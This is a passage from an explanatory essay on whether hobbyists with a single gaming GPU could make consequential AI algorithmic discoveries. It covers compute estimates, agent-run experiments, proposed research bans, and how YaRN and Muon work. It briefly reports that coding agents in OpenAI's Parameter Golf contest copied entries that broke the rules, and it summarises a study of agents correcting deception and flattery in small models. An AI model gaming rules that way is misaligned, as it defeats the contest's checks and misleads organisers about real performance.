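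The most important objection for an outsider came from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. In a comment on Byrnes's post, he argued that the first working version of a new algorithm would be inefficient. It might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and people would run it on a big cluster long before anybody made it efficient enough for a gaming GPU. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on one GPU, somebody with far more hardware will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research.

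The less efficient version came first with language models, since GPT-2 appeared years before the recipes that could let a home graphics card match it. Byrnes would say that a brain-like algorithm is too different for the comparison to hold. But his argument still depends on the efficient version coming early, and the brain's efficiency doesn't show which version people will discover first.

### The last thirty person-years

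Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years covers only the final stretch of development, which begins when the new algorithm does something impressive that clearly bears on AGI. He does not claim that reaching that point will be easy. He thinks the final stretch will take two years at most, and possibly no time at all, because a single training run might cover all of it. *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast based on language models, assumes the same stretch will take millions of person-years.

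His analogy is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. It had no human games to imitate, so getting it to the level of a skilled player took a lot of work, but taking it far beyond that level took very little. A human-level AI could also have more neurons or run faster, and its owner could make many copies of it. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could search the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have written about how the brain works.

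Greenblatt looked at data on a closely related program, AlphaGo Zero. Each tenfold increase in compute improved its play by perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations of human players' ability. He concluded that going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play would take around 30 to 300 times more compute. A frontier lab could supply that immediately, but someone who had needed all their compute to reach human level could not. He also pointed out that computers took many years to pass through the human range in both chess and Go.

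The two also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt expects researchers to combine any new algorithm with language models, or at least to train it on huge amounts of human text. He expects this to make progress smoother and favour whoever has the most compute. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder learning. When a person hears something they don't understand, they say "huh?", and he thinks they would learn less if they automatically repeated it. Greenblatt replied that people learn a great deal from one another, whether or not this is called imitation, and that an AI could do so from far more data.

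Greenblatt, a well-informed critic of the basement scenario, gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less hardware than 32 H100s would build a system that went from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group had created powerful AI. He said he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. This is a personal judgement about a narrow version of the scenario, since Byrnes allows up to two years for that transition.

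Byrnes still holds this view. In July 2026 he added a note saying that it is somewhat misleading to credit the progress of language models to a long series of algorithmic improvements, as many people do. He thinks this account is true only to the extent that language models depend on data and compute, a dependence that a brain-like AI would not share.

### Who would find it first

Even if the algorithm exists and language models lack it, AI agents might find it before any human does. Byrnes doubts that language models will be good enough researchers, which was easier to believe before November 2026. He also says he isn't sure he cares who finds it, because his subject is the world after the discovery. That is reasonable for his purposes, but who finds it matters a great deal to a learner wondering whether their own work could be decisive. The frontier labs have the strongest agents and can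 run far more of them.

In May 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander published *New Paradigms Won't Save You* on Astral Codex Ten. He was addressing people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm, meaning an advance as fundamental as the Transformer or deep learning. He used Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for T years will probably last about T more. In a simple version, the chance of waiting more than t further years is

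T / (T + t)

The Transformer was nine years old, so the rule gave an even chance of an equally important advance within nine more years and a 25% chance within three. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gave a 25% chance within about five years. The rule uses no information about AI except the dates, so these numbers are only a rough guide. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that the next paradigm would arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years".

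Alexander also thinks the labs will not risk chasing a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If that stops, he expects them to spend a few months trying the proposals they already have, and then give the best one as much compute as it can use. On this account, an outsider might supply the idea, but a frontier lab would be the first to build something dangerous with it.

This is less reassuring if Byrnes is right about compute, because the labs' data centres would then be a much smaller advantage. To the extent that the labs ignore other approaches for now, they leave the search to outsiders and academics, but they probably aren't ignoring them completely. In the comments on Astral Codex Ten, a reader who found Byrnes's argument about continual learning persuasive still assumed that companies were working hard on every approach, and wondered what else Ilya Sutskever's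 company Safe Superintelligence would be doing. Another commenter thought that cost and convenience held back models that keep learning after release more than any technical limit did.

### What a learner would have to do

Suppose everything Byrnes says is right, including his claim that the path to AGI is "bottlenecked by researchers playing with toy models" and publishing the results on arXiv, a public archive of papers, and GitHub, a site for sharing code. Our student has also been playing with a toy model, so this might sound like an accusation.

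But the researchers he has in mind are trying to invent learning algorithms that can do what language models can't, and they use small models to test whether their new ideas work. The student's model is small because the student has only one graphics card, and every part of it comes from a published recipe. Reimplementing AlphaZero would be closer to the researchers' subject, but it still wouldn't show anyone how to go beyond AlphaZero.

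Byrnes's view makes most machine-learning courses look less dangerous than the usual view does. If language models are the wrong kind of algorithm, learning to train them contributes little to developing the right kind. In the 2026 interview he compared the two to aeroplanes and rockets, and said that expertise in designing one doesn't necessarily help with the other. He added that this was also why he worried about obscure research, since people dismiss advances towards the right kind of algorithm when they don't improve language models.

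He thinks a learner would start to matter by doing original work on how a machine could learn as the brain does, making progress, and telling other people. He applies this to himself, and when the interviewer asked what the missing learning method might look like, he declined to go into detail because he did not think the world was ready for it. This makes his case harder to check, since he may be keeping some of his reasons private.

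Someone could drift into such work without noticing. Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace language models with something more powerful describes the work in safety-sounding terms, such as "robustness", "adaptability" or "controllability", and he believes most of them are sincere. A student choosing a research project would therefore learn more by asking what the algorithm is supposed to be able to do than by relying on these terms.

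## Discoveries made with little computing power

Most improvements to AI are much more modest than the algorithm Byrnes has in mind. For example, somebody finds a better way to split text into tokens or to adjust the parameters, and the next model needs a little less compute. A frontier lab could adopt such an improvement from an outsider. How likely that is depends partly on how much compute the discovery takes.

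### Thirty-six techniques in two large models

The most direct evidence is in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Barnett studied Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because they were among the best open-weight models of their time and their developers had explained in detail how they made them. From the reports on these models and their predecessors, he listed 36 techniques that the developers used in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

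For each technique, he added up the FLOP used to train every model for the paper that introduced it, including ablations. He also estimated the combined peak speed of the researchers' chips, in trillions of operations per second (TFLOP/s). The two figures can be very different, since somebody testing a new way to split training across thousands of GPUs may need them for only a few minutes.

The table gives some of his estimates. The last column shows how long the gaming card would take to do the same amount of compute, assuming 80 TFLOP/s and ignoring its limited memory.

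| Technique | What it does | Year | Compute (FLOP) | Hardware (TFLOP/s) | Time on the gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 2015 | 9 × 10^18 | 23 | 31 hours |
| Transformer | Relates each token to the others, a step called attention | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 85 | 6 days |
| AdamW | Adjusts the parameters during training | 2017 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 | 2.5 days |
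| RMSNorm | Keeps the numbers inside the model to a steady size | 2019 | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 | 20 days |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less use of slow memory | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 | 3 months |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains the model to predict several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 | Not known | 150 years |

About half of the 36 techniques took no more compute than training GPT-2, which is equivalent to five months on the gaming card. About half would also have been possible on eight H100 GPUs, which together reach about 8,000 TFLOP/s.

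Only about a dozen of the 36 techniques fit within both limits, because the half that meets one limit differs from the half that meets the other. Nine techniques took negligible compute, mostly because they do the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Seven of these nine help developers train very large models, and the researchers tested them on hardware with 24 to 2,300 times the gaming card's peak speed.

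The requirements have also been rising. Excluding the nine cases with negligible compute, Barnett found that the compute behind a new technique grew 2.53× a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Computing speed per dollar grows only about 1.3× a year, so a hobbyist with a fixed budget falls behind by a factor of about two each year. If the trend continues to 2028, the median new technique will take 10^24 FLOP, or about 400 years on a current gaming card. But the trend is in the compute researchers used, and those with many GPUs tend to use them, so some of the later discoveries might have been possible with far less.

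### How many would run on one gaming card

Barnett's appendix lists the hardware for 23 of the techniques. Five used less computing power than the gaming card's peak of 209.5 TFLOP/s, and AdamW used slightly more. The five are byte-pair encoding, the Transformer, RMSNorm, warp specialization (a 2014 method of dividing up work inside a GPU), and a December 2021 method of computing attention with less memory.

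Of the 13 techniques with no hardware listed, 12 took more compute than the card provides in a year. The exception is SentencePiece, a 2018 tool for splitting text into tokens, which took a negligible amount. In total, five or six of the 36 techniques took no more than a year of the card's compute, and the most recent of these is from 2021.

A patient person could have made a few more of these discoveries on the gaming card. The experiments on rotary position embedding, a way for a model to track word order, used hardware about five times as fast, but the card could repeat them in two weeks.

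Even the five discoveries were not hobby projects when they appeared. Google researchers trained the original Transformer on eight P100s, which were data-centre GPUs in 2017. A single gaming card is now faster than all eight combined, but by the time a hobbyist could afford the experiment, the result was already well known.

Barnett also labels each technique by sector, attributing 29 to industry, 7 to academia and none to an unaffiliated individual. Academics account for a much larger share of the techniques that would run on a gaming card, three of five, than of the whole list. The labels are somewhat biased towards big developers because companies tend to cite their own work. For example, DeepSeek developed 5 of the 17 techniques that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3. Individuals do sometimes succeed, despite their absence from this list. Outsiders helped create Muon and YaRN, which also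 ended up in large models.

### What the count leaves out

Barnett's figures cover only the experiments that researchers reported in the final paper. They leave out failed attempts and early exploration, which could have used much more compute. They also leave out the earlier research that each technique built on, and any later work to confirm that it helped larger models. He therefore calls his totals a lower bound on the compute people used. A discovery could require less compute than these totals, because researchers with less hardware would probably run smaller experiments and abandon the unpromising ones sooner.

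The list also covers only open models, so it omits any techniques that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have invented but not published. Those techniques may have taken far more compute to develop, since these labs work at the largest scale.

The most important omission for a hobbyist is post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or to reason. Barnett thinks post-training experiments may need much less compute than pre-training ones. *s1* and TinyZero, the cheap reproductions of reasoning models, were both post-training projects. The count of five or six out of 36 may therefore understate what people can discover on small hardware if they can start from a good model that somebody else has trained.

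### Why a gain at home may vanish at scale

A hobbyist who finds a technique that improves a small model doesn't yet know whether it would improve a large one. Some, like the Transformer, become more valuable with scale, but others become useless.

Findings from short runs on slow chips may not apply to large labs, partly because such runs have their own problems. The New Guard, a little-known website, described 127 experiments on a laptop GPU, all with the same fixed training time. Every "smart" technique made the model worse, and only making it run faster helped. Focusing on speed makes sense for someone with a laptop and a few minutes, but a lab that trains for weeks has different priorities.

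The comparison may also be unfair. If the hobbyist's original code contains a mistake, fixing it looks like progress, but a lab that never made the mistake gains nothing. Two runs of identical code also give slightly different results because the starting parameters are random, so a person who tries a hundred changes and keeps the best will often keep one that did well by chance.

Even a real gain can reverse. As an invented example, suppose a new trick removes 5% of the avoidable loss (the part that a better model could eliminate) in a run of 10^18 FLOP, about three and a half hours on the gaming card. Suppose it also makes the model benefit slightly less from extra compute, so that the exponent α falls from 0.093, the value Gundlach and colleagues measured for the Transformer, to 0.090. At compute C, the avoidable loss with the trick, divided by the avoidable loss without it, is

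0.95 × (C / 10^18)^0.003

This reaches 1 at about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. In a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP, the trick would make the model slightly worse.

Nobody could detect such a small difference in the exponent from a few runs on one card. Developers instead train a series of increasingly large models and check whether the gain holds up. Barnett's table includes an example of how much computation this can take. In 2022, researchers at OpenAI published "fill-in-the-middle", which trains a model to complete a gap in a text, after experiments that took 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP. DeepSeek later used even more, 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP, to test the technique for its own models.

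DeepSeek's test would take 34 years on the gaming card. At the 2025 rental price that a commenter on Byrnes's post used, it would cost about $58,000, which a university group might be able to pay. A test at 1% of the size of a 10^26 FLOP run would cost around $670,000, a routine expense for a frontier lab. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists running more experiments on new ideas among the benefits of more compute.

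An outsider can publish a small result and let the labs test it, but the idea has to look promising enough for a lab to use compute on it rather than on its own researchers' proposals.

### AI agents that run the experiments

Until recently, a hobbyist's own time limited the number of experiments as much as compute did. AI agents have removed much of that limit.

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI then working independently, had an AI agent try for two days to improve the training of a small language model. In this system, which Karpathy called "autoresearch", the agent repeatedly edits one file of training code, trains the model for up to five minutes, and keeps the change if the model's predictions improve. According to Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements.

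Karpathy next applied all 20 changes to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports that the time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.12×. The agent had found that a missing multiplier left the attention too diffuse, that the attention window was too narrow, and that some starting values and training settings were poorly chosen. The changes were mostly corrections to Karpathy's code. They carried over to a model twice as deep, but a frontier run takes about 100,000 times as much compute as GPT-2 did. The agent also needed 35 attempts for each success, which gives some idea of how much failed work Barnett's totals might be missing.

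Other people could use the method immediately. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left autoresearch running overnight on company data and reported a 19% improvement after 37 experiments. Some critics said that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that automatically search through model designs and settings. He replied that the older searches were useless by comparison, because his agent could write any code, learn from previous experiments and look things up online.

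Karpathy expects every frontier lab to use swarms of agents that tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales". A hobbyist can also use agents to tune small models, but testing the ideas at larger scales needs a lab's compute.

OpenAI ran a much larger test of what outsiders can find in small experiments. Its Parameter Golf contest was open from 18 March to 30 April 2026, according to the official terms. Entrants trained the best language model they could in ten minutes on eight H100s, and the model and its code had to fit into 16 MB. Ten minutes on those GPUs is roughly 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which the gaming card can do in under seven hours. The cloud company Runpod provided $1 million of compute.

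In *What Parameter Golf taught us*, OpenAI reports that the contest drew more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, the vast majority of whom mentioned using coding agents. OpenAI scored the models in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. The best verified score fell 13.6% during the contest, from 1.224 to 1.058. A single technique rarely improved the score by more than 1%, and most gains shrank when combined with those of other strong entries.

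Some of the best entries carefully combined earlier ones. Others stored the parameters in fewer bits or found a more compact way to represent capital letters. Much of this effort went into meeting the 16 MB limit, which frontier labs don't have. The agents also produced many near-copies, and when an entry got a very good score by breaking the rules, other agents sometimes copied the invalid idea.

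Agents working without human entrants made slower progress on the same task. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a single agent found 3 improvements in 91 attempts, the best of which lowered the score by 0.00122 bits per byte. A group of specialised agents found 7 in the same number of attempts, the best of which lowered it by 0.00406. Both reductions are well under 1%. The comparison between the single agent and the group is rough because the researchers also changed the agents' software in the meantime.

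Parameter Golf gave outsiders an unusually direct route to a frontier lab, since OpenAI reran every entry on the main leaderboard. OpenAI was also looking for people to hire, as The Decoder pointed out in *OpenAI turns model compression into a talent hunt* when the contest began.

The strongest result for agents on small hardware comes from safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery of the user and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU, and shared the score with the other agents. To prevent shortcuts, the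 researchers barred the agents from using test questions or copying a stronger model's behaviour, and rejected any method that made the model noticeably less capable.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Starting from a human idea did not improve the agents' results. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the GPU, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

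Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts, so it probably includes some luck. But the methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Most hobbyists could not afford a check this good, though the increase in model size is still small compared with the gap to a frontier model.

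In a separate experiment, agents used about 2,400 training examples to bring an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 close to the released model's scores on the same ten problems. Testing the method on a frontier model was possible only because Anthropic, where two of the three authors worked, had an unfinished one.

Chen and colleagues were trying to make models safer, but the same loop can also be used to make them more capable if there is a score to improve. A learner with one GPU and a subscription to a good agent could now find a real improvement without fully understanding it. But the labs can run the same search on thousands of GPUs, so they can probably find whatever improvement an agent finds in a weekend at home.

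### Which rules reach small-scale research

Laws on advanced AI often apply only above a certain amount of training compute. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for its strictest duties on general-purpose models. One US bill would cover only models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Biometric Update says its drafters set that figure high to exclude routine commercial AI. The gaming card would need thousands of years to reach either threshold. Rules like these do not restrict learners, and they would not stop anyone from discovering a better algorithm in a small experiment.

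Barnett asked whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by restricting compute. He concluded that limits alone probably would not slow it dramatically, because about half of the techniques he listed needed less compute than even a very strict limit would have allowed.

He and his colleagues at MIRI later proposed restricting the research as well. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22 FLOP, an amount of computation that would take the gaming card four years. Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues write that this limit should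 have little effect on hobbyists.

The draft's research restrictions have no such exemption for small projects. They cover work that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or dramatically reduce the compute they need, as well as methods for training them outside monitored facilities. An international body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban, and could change those decisions later. Governments would have to prevent banned research within their borders and could not fund, teach or publish it.

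Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about restricting research, but they give three reasons to do it. If the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, ordinary home computers will eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. A sudden advance like the Transformer could bring this about with little warning. An entirely different kind of AI, like the one Byrnes expects, might need very little compute from the start.

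An ordinary machine learning course would probably fall outside the draft, since rebuilding a known technique does not make models more capable. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they want to stop, far fewer than study machine learning. But an original training method would not be exempt just because it was tested on a gaming graphics card. The draft is not in force anywhere, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments currently lack the political will to adopt it.

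A US bill goes further in one respect, because it would ban systems based on what they can do. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026, and it has not become law. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

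The bill also covers less powerful systems. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, explains that the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any one of six "precursor" traits. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can already "automate research to build smarter AI", so the article concludes that the bill would outlaw systems the frontier labs have now.

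The student's small language model lacks this capacity, but an agent that can run hundreds of training experiments over a weekend might have it. In that case, the ban on possession could affect a hobbyist who had downloaded an open-weight model capable of running those experiments.

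## Two outsiders' techniques that large models adopted

Outsiders developed YaRN and Muon, two techniques later used in very large models. YaRN lets a model handle much longer texts, and Muon adjusts a model's parameters during training. Both came from experiments that a determined hobbyist could have afforded.

### How a model keeps track of word order

A language model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. LLaMA, which Meta released in early 2023, had a window of 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text. A longer window lets a model work with a whole code repository or continue a long task without losing the earlier steps.

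In the attention step, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a query and a key. It multiplies one token's query by an earlier token's key, number by number, and adds up the results to get a score. This score determines how much the later token draws on the earlier one. By itself, the score ignores word order, so "dog bites man" would look the same as "man bites dog".

Rotary position embeddings, which the Chinese researcher Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, solve this problem with rotation. They divide the d numbers in each query or key into d/2 pairs and treat each pair as a point on a plane. For a token at position m, they rotate pair j by the angle m × θ_j, where

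θ_j = b^(−2j/d)

and the base b is 10,000. Moving both tokens along by the same distance rotates both points equally and leaves the angle between them unchanged. The score therefore depends on how far apart the tokens are and not on where they stand in the text.

LLaMA has d = 128, which makes 64 pairs. The fastest (j = 0) turns by one radian, or 57 degrees, per token and completes a circle about every six tokens, while the slowest takes about 54,000. The fast pairs distinguish nearby tokens, and the slow ones give a rough idea of distance.

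Problems start when the text is longer than anything in training. Across 2,048 tokens, the slowest pair turns by less than 14 degrees, so the model has had no training on larger angles for that pair. *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is so damaging because the attention score is a sum of waves of different lengths, which can be small throughout the trained range and enormous just outside it. In the paper's illustration, a curve that stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside the trained range went beyond 8,000 outside it.

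On longer texts, LLaMA's perplexity rose above 1,000, about as bad as an untrained model's. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so at 1,000 the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,000 equally likely tokens. More than 10,000 steps of training on longer texts alone extended its usable window only from 2,048 tokens to 2,560.

### A blog post, a Reddit post and Code Llama

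In June 2023 somebody writing under the name kaiokendev published a simple way around this in a blog post. If L is the trained length, L′ the desired length and s = L′/L, the model replaces each position m with

m × L/L′ = m/s

Extending LLaMA's context from 2,048 tokens to 8,192 requires an s of 4, so the model treats the 8,000th token as though it were at position 2,000. Some of the scaled positions are fractions, but rotation works for those too. The angles all stay within the trained range but are closer together.

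Chen and colleagues at Meta had the same idea at about the same time, and learned of the blog post just before they released their paper. They had far more hardware, and used 32 or 128 A100s (data-centre GPUs that came before the H100) to test the method on models with 7 to 65 billion parameters and windows of up to 32,768 tokens. Without further training, the smallest model's perplexity on 8,192 tokens was below 20. After 1,000 training steps it was 6.95, slightly better than the original model's perplexity on 2,048 tokens. They also proved that the scores between trained positions have an upper limit about 600 times smaller than the known limit for scores beyond the trained range.

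This method, linear interpolation, makes the order of neighbouring tokens harder to distinguish, because with s = 4 they differ by only 14 degrees in the fastest pair instead of 57. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, says the method normally needs 1 to 10 billion tokens of extra training and leaves the model slightly worse at short texts.

Within days of Meta's paper, a Reddit user called bloc97 suggested changing the base instead of the positions:

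b′ = b × s^(d/(d−2))

The fastest pair has j = 0, so it turns by one radian per token whatever the base is, and neighbouring tokens remain easy to tell apart. The slowest pair turns exactly s times more slowly, as in linear interpolation, and the pairs in between slow down by intermediate amounts. With s = 8 and d = 128, the base rises from 10,000 to about 83,000. The name "NTK-aware" refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how neural networks learn. According to the theory, networks have trouble learning fine detail from an input such as a position unless its encoding includes fast-changing components.

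The change took three lines of code. bloc97 tested it on the smallest LLaMA model with 40 long prompts and found that, without fine-tuning (further training), it reduced quality much less than linear interpolation did. bloc97 wrote in the post that they had derived the formula over lunch and lacked the time and resources to fine-tune a model.

About two months later, Meta released Code Llama, a family of models for programming. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) report raising the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 and then training the models on sequences of 16,384 tokens. The models remained stable on sequences of up to 100,000 tokens. The researchers describe their method as similar to Chen and colleagues' interpolation, except that they changed the base instead of scaling down all the frequencies by the same factor.

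In *YaRN*, Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023) identify this as bloc97's method under another name, "adjusted base frequency". Bowen Peng is bloc97, so he had an interest in making this claim, but the formulas support it. Both methods leave the positions unchanged and change only the base. Meta's contribution was to choose a much larger base and pay for the training. By bloc97's formula, a base of 1,000,000 corresponds to a window about 90 times as long, far more than Code Llama's actual increase.

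Barnett credits the base-frequency change to Meta in his table, so his count of techniques from industry includes at least one that an individual had already posted on Reddit in essentially the same form. Meta's researchers could have found it independently, as Chen and colleagues did with linear interpolation.

### From Reddit to DeepSeek

The NTK-aware method worked well without training, but after fine-tuning it did worse than linear interpolation because some pairs still turned slightly beyond the trained range. Finding the best base also took trial and error. Peng posted a correction on GitHub. Jeffrey Quesnelle, who used the name emozilla, had meanwhile suggested on Reddit that s should increase with the length of the text, so that unnecessary stretching would not worsen results on short prompts.

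The two then wrote *YaRN* with Honglu Fan and Enrico Shippole. By this time Peng and Quesnelle were at Nous Research, a small AI company, and Fan was at EleutherAI and the University of Geneva. The paper gives no affiliation for Shippole.

YaRN treats each pair according to r, the number of full turns it makes within the original window:

r = L × θ_j / 2π

A pair with r above 32 keeps its speed. Training has already covered all its angles many times, and the model needs it to order nearby tokens. A pair with r below 1 slows down by the full factor s, so that it never reaches an unfamiliar angle. Between these limits, YaRN mixes the two:

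θ′_j = (1 − γ) × θ_j/s + γ × θ_j, where γ = (r − 1)/31

For LLaMA's window of 2,048 tokens, pairs that complete a circle in under 64 tokens therefore don't change. YaRN also multiplies every attention score by (0.1 × ln s + 1)², which is about 1.6 when s = 16. This concentrates attention on fewer tokens. Peng and colleagues found this factor by trying different values on LLaMA models and fitting a curve to the ones that gave the lowest perplexity, rather than deriving it from theory. They also found the limits of 1 and 32 by experiment.

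They extended the context window of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 4,096 to 128,000 tokens in 600 training steps, which took 384 hours of A100 time. The gaming card would need roughly a month to do that much computation, and it doesn't have enough memory to train a model this size in full. By their figures, the equivalent stage for the smallest Code Llama took 6,400 hours.

YaRN had the lowest perplexity on long documents, but Peng's GitHub correction alone, without the sharper attention, did better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four possible answers per question. The original LLaMA model scored 35.7% on MMLU. After 400 steps of training for a window 16 times as long, it scored 32.7% with Peng's correction, 30.0% with YaRN and 27.7% with the NTK-aware method. With linear interpolation it scored 25.9%, which is almost the same as guessing.

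Developers adopted these methods quickly. Peng and colleagues report that Alibaba's Qwen 7B already used Quesnelle's version when they wrote their paper. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model*, a 2025 survey, reports that DeepSeek's main models used YaRN from V2 in May 2024 to the reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and that InternLM2, another Chinese model, used an NTK method.

DeepSeek's own reports confirm this. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) both give the limits as 1 and 32, the values Peng and colleagues had found for Llama. DeepSeek first trained V3 on sequences of 4,000 tokens, then applied YaRN and trained it for 1,000 steps at 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 at 128,000. These 2,000 steps covered about 126 billion tokens. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so by the 6ND formula the steps took at least 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, which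 would take the gaming card 11 years. Only a company or a very well-funded university could have tried YaRN on a model like this.

The Reddit posts were also useful as a starting point. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) describes extending a Llama 3 model to 64,000 tokens. Quesnelle's rule gave a base of 4 million, but 8 million worked better. At 512,000 tokens the rule gave 64 million, and larger values again worked better. Somebody still had to pay for experiments to find these better values.

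Methods for long texts have since changed. DeepSeek's V4 models still use rotary embeddings, but they handle a million tokens partly by compressing earlier text. Sakana AI's *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* proposes removing the embeddings altogether after they have helped train the model.

### How Muon adjusts the parameters

Muon is an optimizer, a more basic part of training. An optimizer is a rule for turning the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) into a step that lowers the loss. For years the standard optimizer was AdamW, which sets each parameter's step size separately, based on that parameter's recent gradients.

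Most parameters in a language model belong to matrices, or tables of numbers, and Muon treats each matrix as a unit. It first adds up recent gradients, giving less weight to older ones:

M_t = μ × M_(t−1) + G_t

Here G_t is the current gradient matrix, M_t is the running total, and μ is a constant, typically 0.95. The running total is called momentum, and many other optimizers also use it. Muon differs from them by orthogonalising M_t, which means giving every independent pattern in the matrix the same strength.

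For example, suppose that after the first batch M is

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Row 2 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

This matrix is the sum of a strong pattern, with 5 in every position, and a weak one, with 0.5 on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and −0.5 elsewhere. Their strengths, or singular values, are 10 and 1. On its first step, AdamW would divide each number by its own size and change all four parameters equally, which would erase the weak pattern. Muon gives both patterns a strength of 1. The strong pattern then has 0.5 everywhere and the weak one is unchanged, so they add up to 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

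The exact calculation is slow on a GPU, so Muon approximates it with a Newton–Schulz iteration, which needs only matrix multiplication. It divides M by the square root of the sum of its squared entries (10.05 in this case) to get X, and then repeatedly replaces X with

3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. This leaves the patterns alone and changes each singular value σ to 3.4445σ − 4.7750σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵. In the example, the two strengths develop as follows.

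| Iterations | Strong pattern | Weak pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.338 |
| 2 | 1.109 | 0.989 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.710 |
| 4 | 1.097 | 1.103 |
| 5 | 0.702 | 0.709 |

After five iterations the strengths are almost equal, but neither is exactly 1. The resulting matrix has 0.705 on the diagonal and −0.003 elsewhere. Muon multiplies this matrix by the learning rate, a small number that controls the size of each step, and subtracts the result from the parameters.

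The odd-looking coefficients make weak patterns grow quickly, by a factor of about 3.4 in the first iteration. The developers found that this speed mattered more than bringing the patterns' strengths to exactly 1. They suspect that Muon works well because rare patterns in the gradient matter for learning but have little influence in other optimizers. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that Muon works.

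### A race to train GPT-2

Keller Jordan introduced Muon in October 2024 in a public contest called Modded NanoGPT. He was not working for a frontier lab at the time, though OpenAI hired him later. Entrants use eight H100s to train a language model as quickly as they can to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text, which is roughly the level of the smallest GPT-2. The initial time was 45 minutes, equivalent to about 30 hours on the gaming card. By late 2025 the record was just over two minutes, which takes less computation than the student used to train the small language model.

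The contest avoids a common problem with home experiments, in which an apparent discovery only corrects a mistake in the original code. A new optimizer has to beat the best time anyone has achieved with the old one, and competitors have a strong incentive to tune the old one well. Jordan has said that he learns little about whether an optimizer works from a paper full of good results, and that he trusts only speed contests. He announced Muon in a blog post instead of a formal paper.

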